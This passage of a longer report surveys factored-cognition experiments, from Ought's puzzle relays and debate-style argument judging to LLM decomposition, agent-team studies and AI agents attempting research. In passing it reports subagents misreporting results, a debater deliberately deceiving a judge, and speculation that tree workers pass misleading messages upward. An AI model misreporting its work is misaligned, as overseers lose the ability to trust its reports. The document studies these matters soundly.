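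The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually take some insight and a short program to solve. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A chain ended when someone produced a correct answer, which the website would confirm. Ought estimated that one of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

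In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They worked for 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 problems they started. Of those 40, 25 had chains of more than five people. Ought's earlier count, from December 2018, was 98 people, 281 turns and the same four solutions.

The relay solved four of the 40 problems, but its 48 hours of work averaged only about 72 minutes per problem. That is within the range a single person would have needed, before adding time to read other people's notes. Many chains probably stopped too early to show whether the relay could have solved their problems.

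Some chains went well. Players solved the problem Prize Strings in three turns because they quickly built on each other's work. On another problem, A Scoop of Blancmange, thirteen turns produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, but the problem was still counted as unsolved.

The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. The task was to count numbers that contain all ten digits and in which neighbouring digits always differ by one. The players' program kept a record of which digits each number had used, but one line failed to mark the first digit. The players made good progress on everything else, but the bug was still there when the last of them finished. Each newcomer had ten minutes to understand the puzzle, read a long program and notice a single wrong value in it, whereas someone who had written the whole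 program would already have known what that line was for.

### Habits that helped

In the relay, players didn't have to write self-contained subtasks, and everyone could see the whole problem. But the time limit pushed people towards such subtasks anyway. If reading the puzzle and the notes takes most of a turn, the only useful thing a player can do in the remaining time is a job that an earlier player has marked out.

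One player later said that progress came most easily when the notes included a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Any programmer can do that in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle. In other chains, the same player opened ten pages of notes with no obvious next step and spent the entire turn reading. Players could rarely hand over bug fixes in this way, because fixing a bug took knowledge of both the puzzle and the code.

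Players got into the habit of tagging their notes with brackets and striking out dead ends, so that the next person knew what to skip. Some used a turn only to tidy the document and list what to do next. Three practices seemed helpful to Ought: planning for the next player's turn, including restating the problem in simpler words; writing tests for separate parts of the solution; and keeping a task list that marked which items were ready and which were still too vague.

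Ought concluded that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than ordinary work on these problems. It said "probably" because it had not rigorously compared the relay with people working alone. Ought also noted that some volunteers could not have solved these problems alone either, so a failed chain may show nothing about splitting the work. Players could not be sure that the strangers before them had left correct code. They also needed several turns to learn that the team gains more when they make the next player's work easier than when they get as far as they can themselves.

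During the same autumn, Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions on Mosaic, where participants did have to work in a tree. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Nearly all the sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, and participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours. Ought came to think that the short time limit made people frantic, and that it would be better to limit how many characters each person could read and write. It was confident that participants would learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. Overall, it concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

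### From producing answers to checking them

In March 2019 Ought switched from dividing the work of producing an answer among people to dividing the work of choosing between finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains the change partly by the number of pieces needed to build an answer from nothing, which was enormous for any interesting task. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. And if an expert or AI system can already give good answers, it makes sense to use them and split up only the checking.

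In the new experiments, a judge had to answer a question such as what a music critic thought of an album, while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review offered different answers, and one of them was trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. The experts gave rival answers to each of these too, and a different judge chose between them by the same method. This continued until a judge was willing to decide without asking more questions. The experts could argue as they liked but could not invent quotations. The method is close to the debate game, except that each judge handles one question and never sees the rest of the dispute.

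By late 2019 Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably. One tree ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, without answering the question at the top. Ought then changed the rules so that the two experts explored a single branch and conceded the others.

The search for good ways to split questions also went badly. Ought had expected players who knew the rules and got feedback to discover good strategies by trying to win, but many of their strategies were too specific to album reviews and the rules of the game. Ought concluded that a few people would have to focus fully on the problem, preferably people with some training in probability and logic. This is evidence about the practicability claim because finding the decomposition was difficult, as well as running it.

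Under one proposal, the judge would always ask the experts what procedure to use for deciding between the two answers, and then follow it. Ought found this idea and several others promising, but judged none of them sufficient alone.

### Judging one step of an argument

Ought's next experiment, published in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, used much smaller trees and dropped the live questioning. An expert read a complete Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert was at least 90 per cent confident either that the claim was true or that it was false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true, and another expert added short quotations from the review to undermine each step.

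Each claim came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, several smaller claims supported the main one, and quotations supported each smaller claim. Some judges saw a smaller claim with its quotations and said how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with the smaller ones and said how likely the main claim was, assuming all the smaller ones were true. Each judge was supposed to see only one step of the argument.

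At least four people judged every step. Ought combined their estimates using a percentile, which is one point in the range of estimates. For example, if four judges say 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5 per cent. A step passed if this number exceeded a set threshold, and the whole claim passed only if every step did.

Ought built 51 trees and had enough judgments to analyse 49 of them, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Those 49 trees received 2,722 judgments, more than half of them on the 207 steps at depth 2. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and accuracy is the share of verdicts that were right.

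| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1: claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2: claim, smaller claims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 each add up to 51 trees, although Ought says it limited the analysis to 49. The discrepancy is small, but the deeper trees' advantage is small too. Depth 1 gave 33 correct verdicts out of 51 and depth 2 gave 34 out of 49, and Ought says its results don't show whether the difference is significant.

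The bigger problem is that Ought chose the percentile and the threshold after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80 per cent. The top row shows how much this can inflate a method's results. Judges at depth 0 had no evidence. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to guess, they were right for only 20 of the 51 trees. The fitted settings still gave them perfect precision, by accepting two claims that happened to be true and rejecting the rest. A rule that rejected every claim would have been right about 51 per cent of the time.

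Results at depth 2 also vary widely with the settings. Requiring the median estimate for each step to exceed 75 per cent gives a precision of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, accuracy is 0.59. The figures in the table use the first percentile and a threshold of 23, so almost the lowest estimate decided each step, and one very doubtful judge could get a claim rejected even if most accepted it. Averaging would have let more false claims through, because the judges' mean estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, even when the claim was false. As the previous section showed, adding votes does little to correct an error that most voters share.

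People who see one step can still sometimes spot the bad one. When Ought took the 25th percentile for every step, nine trees with false claims contained a step below 25 per cent, against one tree with a true claim. It is hard to say how far this would carry over to other arguments, because Ought's own staff wrote the claims, knew the purpose of the experiment, and were told to choose claims that suit a depth-2 tree. Many participants also judged more than one step of the same tree, although Ought excluded those who said that this had influenced them. Ought listed these flaws itself and called the analysis exploratory.

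### Why the judges went wrong

Ought also read through the mistakes the method made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50, when it accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. The reasons for these mistakes are more useful than the scores, because they show what a person can miss when judging one step of an argument.

Judges often failed to notice missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that the political statement of a film banned by China had spread around the world. The smaller claims supporting it were that the reviewer stressed the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Together they sound convincing, but none of them gives the reviewer's reason for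 being glad, which was the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could see the gap but could reply only with quotations, and the reviewer never wrote that the political statement was not the reason.

The experiment's rules caused much of that trouble, and Ought proposed letting the opposing side make its own claims. The commission's critic isn't restricted in this way, so it could write that nothing in the draft supports a particular step.

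Other mistakes happened because the relevant evidence was spread across a whole review. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the group as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", so a judge who saw only those might reasonably think the claim more likely true than not. Anyone who had read the review would have put the probability below 10 per cent, since the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties and mentioned, for example, that one was a college graduate. But these clues were scattered through a text of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal quotation could have only about 200.

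The same problem affected true claims. One review described how a woman named Ruth puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a jerk in a smoke-belching pickup truck, and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her novel. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence gives much evidence of its quality. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the twelve false rejections. Ought expected larger trees to help, and they might, if someone can write down what the paragraph conveys and cite enough of it to persuade a judge. The experiment didn't test this, and a judge who needs the whole paragraph is no longer working on a small piece.

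Many steps were also too complicated. Judges had to weigh a rebuttal against a quotation, or decide whether a slight difference in wording mattered. This complexity contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances, mostly in the same trees that lacked evidence. Smaller steps could help, but there would be more of them, and under the weakest-link rule every extra step is another chance to reject a true claim.

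Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and chose the quotations contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false rejections, so much of the failure had nothing to do with splitting up the work.

### Wentworth's reading

In 2022 John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), wrote that the relay confirmed something he thought obvious, that people cannot, in general, divide thinking into small pieces. He thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knew this. He called his post a deliberately uncharitable rant and not his considered opinion, but he defended its main claim in the discussion that followed.

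Wentworth's account of the relay came from a participant, and parts of it don't match what Ought published. He said each player had five minutes, though he wasn't sure of the figure; it was ten. He also said that progress was mostly not cumulative, and that in the end one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the entire problem in a single turn. Ought's published examples show players building on earlier work in several chains, and none shows one player solving a whole problem alone. Only four of the 40 problems were solved, so this can't have happened often. Wentworth also remembered the experiment as still to come in the summer of 2019, more than half a year after the relay had finished.

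His wider argument does not depend on the relay. Suppose a business owner and a lawyer are drawing up a contract. The owner knows roughly what the contract should achieve but little law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. Although people have had strong reasons to solve this problem for centuries, Wentworth expects that an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a much better contract than the pair. He reported seeing the same thing with product designers and software engineers.

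He accepted that assembly lines and competitive markets divide work well, but denied that every problem can be divided. A plan that relies on division throughout can fail because of one necessary subproblem that can't be. This objection seems right about HCH, in which every worker has only a short time, and about the completeness claim. It is much less damaging to a commission whose members do the indivisible parts themselves. Owners and lawyers also produce usable contracts together, even if one person who knew everything would do better.

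### Conflicting interests or costly communication

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, objected that Wentworth was carrying over lessons from organisations whose employees, unlike the workers in HCH, have different interests and are expensive. Dai pointed out that the economic theories of why firms and markets waste effort all assume that the participants want different things. Without that assumption, nearly all the waste disappears from the models. The workers in HCH are copies of one person, so they should have no reason to claim credit they haven't earned or to protect a department. And if coordination is the bottleneck, the tree can add more coordinators at almost no cost.

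Wentworth replied that bad messages can reach the top of the tree without anybody intending harm. A worker far down might ignore its small question and send back a warning that whoever asked the top question urgently needs to know something, followed by an argument. If the argument is gripping, the worker above passes it on, true or not. In a tree with an enormous number of workers, many such messages would be sent up, and the ones people were most inclined to repeat would reach the top. He added that people tend to reflexively hide evidence against their own answers, and that copies of a person would do the same. He had also worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

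Another participant in the discussion gave the example of a group of housemates who, early in the Covid pandemic, spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could safely do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. The housemates already trusted each other to be honest, but the charge made life much easier because each person could see what their plans cost the others. Dai granted that people who trust each other still have to work to find such things out, but he saw no explanation of why shared goals and unlimited free labour together would not be enough to overcome this. He was himself sceptical of HCH, partly for other reasons.

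As far as anyone has reported, all the players in the relay wanted to solve the puzzle, but one wrong line still survived to the end of a chain of 41. So good will is not enough when strangers have ten minutes each. This supports Wentworth's view that passing on information is hard in itself, but it is little evidence of how practised copies of one worker would do with as many turns as they like.

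Before anyone played, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote that one of the harder puzzles would probably take a relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him. Afterward, he was still more hopeful than Wentworth. He thought players might have done much better if they had agreed on a method beforehand, and that a system made of copies of one AI model would have to work out its method only once. Wentworth accepted that point but said anyone relying on it should make it central to their proposal and test it on people now.

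Goldhaber, who ran the relay, said the groups did not find the puzzles easy. He couldn't tell whether the choice of puzzles, the mix of players or the software was to blame, so he concluded little about factored cognition as a whole. He did learn that players needed to be able to hide everything the next person didn't need, and that a good way to set up a subtask was to decide first exactly what it should return.

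### From Mosaic to Elicit

Ought kept Mosaic as its main experimental tool through 2019 and began building a more flexible version that could run several kinds of question-and-answer experiment. Ought later turned to building a product. In its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session from August 2022, Ought explained that its early findings had seemed brittle. When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the method was wrong or the task, such as judging film reviews, was a poor test of it. A product with real users would at least settle which tasks were worth studying.

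The product was Elicit, an AI research assistant that helps people review scientific papers, and Ought described its design as an implementation of factored cognition. For example, a user might want to know whether a trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was getting the real treatment. The system could split this into whether the participants were blinded and whether the researchers were. It could then break the first question down into whether the trial used a placebo, and that into whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A language model can answer the last question by pointing to the words. By then, according to Ought, more than 45,000 people had tried Elicit and about 10,000 used it each month, and users said it saved them an hour or two a week.

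This split is useful because researchers have largely agreed on what "double-blind" means, so somebody can design the questions once and reuse them on thousands of papers. The commission has no agreed list of what makes a programme to cool the planet acceptable. Ought hoped to extend the approach to journalism, think tanks and policy work, where tasks are vaguer and feedback is slow, but it also worried about splitting up tasks that didn't need to be split. In September 2022 Ought published a tutorial on writing programs that combine many small calls to a language model.

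## Language models working on divided tasks

The average player in Ought's relay took fewer than three turns, too few to become good at the game. A program can send a language model thousands of small requests, or calls, at once, repeat the full instructions in each, and discard any reply that looks wrong. Each call costs so little that the program can ask the same question ten times and use the most common answer. But the model still sees only the text in each call, and someone has to find a good way to split the question. Repeating a question also doesn't correct a mistake that appears in all ten replies.

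### Early programs

EleutherAI, a research collective, tested the idea on arithmetic with GPT-3, a model from 2020. GPT-3 evaluated simple nested expressions correctly 15 per cent of the time when it had to answer directly, and 66 per cent of the time when the examples it was given showed the working one bracket at a time. With three levels of nesting, showing the working raised accuracy from about 2 to 17 per cent. On word problems with five answer options, GPT-3 scored about 22 per cent with or without worked examples, hardly better than guessing. EleutherAI attributed this to messy data and to leaps of understanding that the worked examples left out.

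In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole books, although it could read only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of about ten, and repeated this until one remained. People wrote sample summaries and chose between rival ones at each level, and the team trained the model on their choices. None of them had to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that each piece of training data would have cost more than 50 times as much without the splitting.

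To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6, as did some human summaries, but the model's average was well below the human average. Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors carried over from one step to the next. The whole-book summaries also tended to read like lists of events.

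Some mistakes came from the splitting itself. The model reported a proposal of marriage in *Pride and Prejudice* because it had only a passage in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues expected trouble with mystery novels, where a detail becomes important two hundred pages later, and with feelings that build up through many small hints. Each hint is too minor for a chapter summary, so the final summary could miss a main theme of the book. The historian who noticed a government's promises becoming vaguer relied on the same kind of evidence.

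Wu and colleagues illustrate decomposition with a task close to the commission's own, writing a report on ways to deal with climate change. They divide it first into a request for the most promising measures, and then into narrower questions, such as how effective it is to reduce food waste. They did not run this example. They chose to work with books, partly because a simple program can divide them, and left open how many natural tasks could be divided at all.

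Ought had found that people struggled to invent good ways to split tasks, so it tried letting a developer build them by trial and error. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The developer starts with a crude split, runs it on papers for which the right answers are known, finds the model call that went wrong, splits or rewords that call, and runs the program again.

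One of Ought's tasks was to say whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. Ought's existing program answered from the paragraph it rated most relevant. It often picked the wrong one, so the developers had the model check every paragraph for evidence and then combined the results. On papers kept aside for testing, correct yes-or-no answers rose from 71 to 98 per cent, and correct descriptions of the placebo from 25 to 65 per cent. Accuracy also rose from 53 to 70 per cent for reporting how many participants kept to their treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent for answering questions about papers on language processing.

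These gains are real, but they have limits that matter for the commission. The placebo test used only 20 descriptions. On the yes-or-no question, a short list of keywords did almost as well as the finished program, scoring 94 per cent. One branch, designed to copy the developers' own reasoning, listed the groups in each trial and checked whether any had received a placebo, but it contributed almost nothing. Most importantly, the developers could see which call had failed because they always knew what the result should have been, whereas nobody has a known correct answer to check against when deciding whether to cool the planet.

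Getting every part right may not be enough either. Reppert and colleagues cite work by Press and colleagues, who found that when a model had answered all the subquestions correctly, it still got the whole question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. The gap narrowed when the model showed its reasoning step by step or asked itself follow-up questions.

### A million steps without an error

Extreme splitting has had its most striking success on a puzzle called the Towers of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. In tests from 2025, leading models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

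In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks by making a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, for every move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new positions, which the program passed to the next call.

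The program made several calls for each move and accepted an answer when it had three more votes than any other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong answer, the probability that the right answer gets a lead of k votes first is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Suppose one call in a thousand is wrong, roughly the rate in this experiment. Without voting, a perfect run of a million moves is practically impossible. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35 per cent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives 99.9 per cent. Even a model that was wrong one time in ten would need a lead of only eight votes for a 95 per cent chance. The required lead grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if each call makes several moves, the cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because two calls count as votes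 for the same answer only if their whole sequences match.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and they nearly were. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs of the model never made a mistake on the same move. In the full run, though, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Replies that were very long or broke the required format tended to be wrong in the same way, so the program discarded them instead of repairing them.

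Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short piece of ordinary code also solves the puzzle. They wanted to know whether language models could reliably carry out a very long plan, so they put the plan in every prompt. They distinguish execution, which is following a plan, from insight, which is coming up with one, and tested only execution.

The puzzle also suits the method in other ways. Its steps were defined before the run began. Every move has one correct answer under the given strategy, so the program can count votes by checking whether replies match exactly. A worker needs to know nothing about the previous moves except the positions of the 20 disks, which fit in a short message. Meyerson and colleagues state informally that, at each step, a correct answer must be likely and no wrong answer may be more likely. If a model voted on how to weigh rain in one country against heat in another,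 the commission could not tell whether this requirement was met.

In a preliminary experiment on insight, Meyerson and colleagues had some model calls propose ways to split a problem, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the pieces or vote on ways to combine them. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way, or would take too much computation to split. They hope that useful splits exist somewhere between a chip's elementary operations and the whole problem. That hope is the practicability claim, which a puzzle with a known solution cannot test.

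### One agent or several

Most current systems split work into larger pieces and give them to agents. An agent is a language model that repeatedly uses a tool such as a search engine, reads the result and decides what to do next. An agent that answers one set question and stops is close to a bounded tool, although it chooses its own steps and finds some of its own material.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, a coordinator handed out subtasks and combined the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams had a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. The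 study gave single agents and teams the same tools and matched their total computation, so each team member had fewer steps than an agent working alone.

| Type of task | Success rate of one agent | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% |
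| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

Averaged over all the tasks and teams, the change was −0.3 per cent, but teams made a large difference to particular tasks. The records of individual runs help to explain why. A single agent assessing a merger searched the news, then the company's filings, and ran out of steps before it had looked at anything closely. In a team, separate agents studied the regulation, the filings and the effect on operations, and the coordinator combined what they found. A single agent crafting a wall in Minecraft looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall in three steps. In a team, one agent checked the recipe and another checked the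 inventory, though both checks were trivial, and only the third agent did any necessary work.

Difficulty alone does not explain this. Kim and colleagues scored each set of tasks for complexity, and financial analysis and Minecraft planning scored almost the same, 0.41 and 0.42. But in Minecraft, unlike in financial analysis, each action changes the situation that the next one has to deal with.

Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to make results worse once one agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in new data. The model was better at predicting which of the five arrangements would work best, and correctly identified it in 87 per cent of held-out cases.

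They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold, against about fourfold for centralised ones. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures. The share of tasks that ended in failure rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The poor results of independent teams do not count against Meyerson and colleagues' method, because those teams never voted.

Kim and colleagues classify the failures using a list of 14 types by Cemri and colleagues. Some failures come from a badly specified task, some from agents that misunderstand or work against each other, and some from a missing or poor check of the result. Ought's relay had examples of all of these except perhaps open conflict. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, when agents built web applications, teams of about eight used the least computation per agent. In larger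 teams, coordination used more computation than the extra agents saved. The study compared computation rather than quality, so a larger team might still have produced a better application.

### Sound engineering and rejected research

A commission's decision is more like a research project than like any of these tasks, because part of the job is to work out what to do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on such projects, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a certain type of prediction model becomes less accurate on new data.

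An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and the open web, and it could hand work to subagents. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would for the conference, and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Most of the separate jobs went well. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Their early ideas resembled the ones the human authors had started with. Five times, a subagent misreported a result, and the main agent caught it each time. The agents also had access to good criticism from separate AI reviewers, who saw only the draft and found many of the faults that the human experts later found.

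The agents made poor use of that criticism. The AI reviewers listed the fatal faults among many small ones, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. When reviewers said an experiment was too narrow, the agents added a caveat or made a smaller claim. The agent working on the alarm question tried six approaches, dropped them all within fourteen hours after small tests, and then spent more than a hundred hours on a paper arguing that no approach of that kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed tests to that conclusion "a huge leap". Neither agent started from scratch, and each left more than half its budget for model use unspent.

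So the whole project can fail even when its parts are good, because the agents never worked out what the parts meant for the project. The agents did badly at outcome-monitoring and conflict resolution, which were among the doubtful entries in the table of what a commission could hand over.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written them, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or got stuck on an early conclusion. The instructions required a paper and did not allow the agent to report that it had failed. No human team worked under the same deadline, though lack of time seems a weak explanation for the results because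 the agents finished with money left over.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in OpenAI's software, and got much the same result. This time the agent spent all its money in just over two days, mostly on trying ideas. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in this kind of research.

The experiment is evidence against the completeness claim, at least for these models, because the agents had to do everything. It is much weaker evidence about a person who works with tools. An expert who read the AI reviewers' lists might have picked out the fatal faults in minutes and ordered a fresh start, but Kirgis and colleagues did not test this. They also point out that both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good research or would reject everything.

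### When splitting becomes a choice

Wu and colleagues had to split books because their model could not read a whole book at once. Reppert and colleagues' programs gained mostly by helping a model find the relevant parts of a long paper. At the time, a model given the paper in a single prompt got only 30 per cent of the placebo descriptions right. Models can now read much longer documents and work on one task for much longer, and Kim and colleagues therefore doubt how much teams will add. If their estimate of 45 per cent is roughly right, every improvement in single agents increases the number of tasks on which a team does harm.

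METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by their time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks cannot measure such lengths reliably.

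Success half the time is a low standard for a decision that affects the whole world. METR's tasks are also mostly software work with checkable results. The research questions in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment took people months, but length was not the only reason the agents struggled with them. A model with a 16-hour horizon may be able to finish the commission's rainfall analysis without splitting it into parts, and still be no better at recognising that rainfall was the wrong thing to analyse.

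Splitting a task can be useful even when a model can do all of it at once. Someone who doubts a line in one of Wu and colleagues' book summaries can trace it down the tree to the passage it came from. Reppert and colleagues argue for training and running models on steps that people can understand. They worry that systems that learn only from ratings of their final answers may learn to produce answers that merely look good. They name long-range forecasts, and policy decisions that rely on them, as cases where the reasoning matters as much as the result. The particle programme is a clear example, since the result will not be known for decades.

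Meyerson and colleagues also argue that a call with one small job and little information is easier to audit and confine, and that small models, which they consider less dangerous, can do most of the work. They did not test these claims. People can't read every step of a very long process. At ten seconds a step, one person would need about 2,900 hours to check the puzzle's million moves. An auditor could check a sample of the moves because they are so alike, but a commission's questions vary too much for an auditor to learn much about the rest from a sample.

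Splitting the work for safety also makes answers worse if a model that reads everything gives better ones. Reppert and colleagues expected systems trained on final answers to outperform step-by-step systems unless developers built better tools for the latter. The commission could avoid some of the loss by letting one model read the whole archive and then splitting only the checking, as Ought did with people in 2019. For instance, one call could compare each quotation in the answer with its source, and another could look for letters that count against the answer. These checks would catch invented evidence and might catch one-sided evidence, but they would not catch a wrong choice of question.

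### Which tasks split well

The experiments suggest several features that decide whether splitting works. The particle decision has parts on both sides of nearly every line.

| Feature | Where splitting worked | Where it failed or would be likely to fail | The particle decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the steps known beforehand? | The Hanoi puzzle, with its strategy in every prompt | Research projects, where a failed test should change the plan | Known for estimating rice losses; unknown for finding options such as a short trial |
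| Does what a worker needs fit in a short message? | The positions of 20 disks | Hints spread through a novel | Yes for how fast particles fall; doubtful for whether a government will keep its promise |
| Can the parts run side by side? | News and filings about a merger | Minecraft crafting | Yes for studies of single regions; no for flight schedule, consent and duration |
| Can somebody check each part? | Placebo descriptions, against known answers | Research drafts, where reviewers agreed on the faults but the agents misjudged their weight | Partly for rainfall, against the Pinatubo record; no for weights between regions |
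| Are mistakes independent? | Nearly so in the Hanoi puzzle | Several calls that share a false assumption | Often for arithmetic slips; probably not for moral assumptions |

Much of the work behind the decision, probably most of it by volume, therefore looks suitable for splitting. The commission could have hundreds of regional studies done in parallel, with several model calls for each figure. Fewer parts are hard to split, but the regional studies depend on them because they determine which regions to study, how long a programme to consider and which alternatives to compare it with.

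Questions that seemed settled also tend to reopen. Suppose the regional studies show that a fifty-year programme would ruin harvests in one country, while a ten-year one would not. The commission then has to reconsider duration, consent and cost, and send out new requests. Software that follows its first plan would finish the remaining studies of the fifty-year version and add a caveat about the harvests. Whoever runs the tools has to be willing to stop that work halfway and change the plan.

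## Summarising, forecasting and critiquing as parts of a judgment

Each of the commission's three tools works on input that somebody else supplies. The summariser needs documents and a sense of what matters in them, the forecaster needs a question that will have a definite answer, and the critic needs a draft. How much of the judgment the tools cover depends on how well they do these jobs and on where their inputs come from.

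### Summaries that claim too much

A commissioner who asks for a two-page summary of several thousand papers will not read them, so she relies on the summary to keep the limits researchers put on their findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models keep those limits. They had ten models write 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading scientific and medical journals.

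Three changes can make a summary broader than the finding it reports. The summary can leave out the number or group that limited a claim. It can move a result from the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample sounds like a general truth. Or it can turn a description into advice. For example, one abstract reported that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients.

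Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Plain request | Request that forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee can only guess why. Lowering the randomness of the output worked much better, cutting the odds of a broad conclusion by 76 per cent.

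Experts had also written short summaries of the 100 full articles for a digest that doctors read. Those summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. Peters and Chin-Yee compared them with summaries by models, not including Claude, and found that the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

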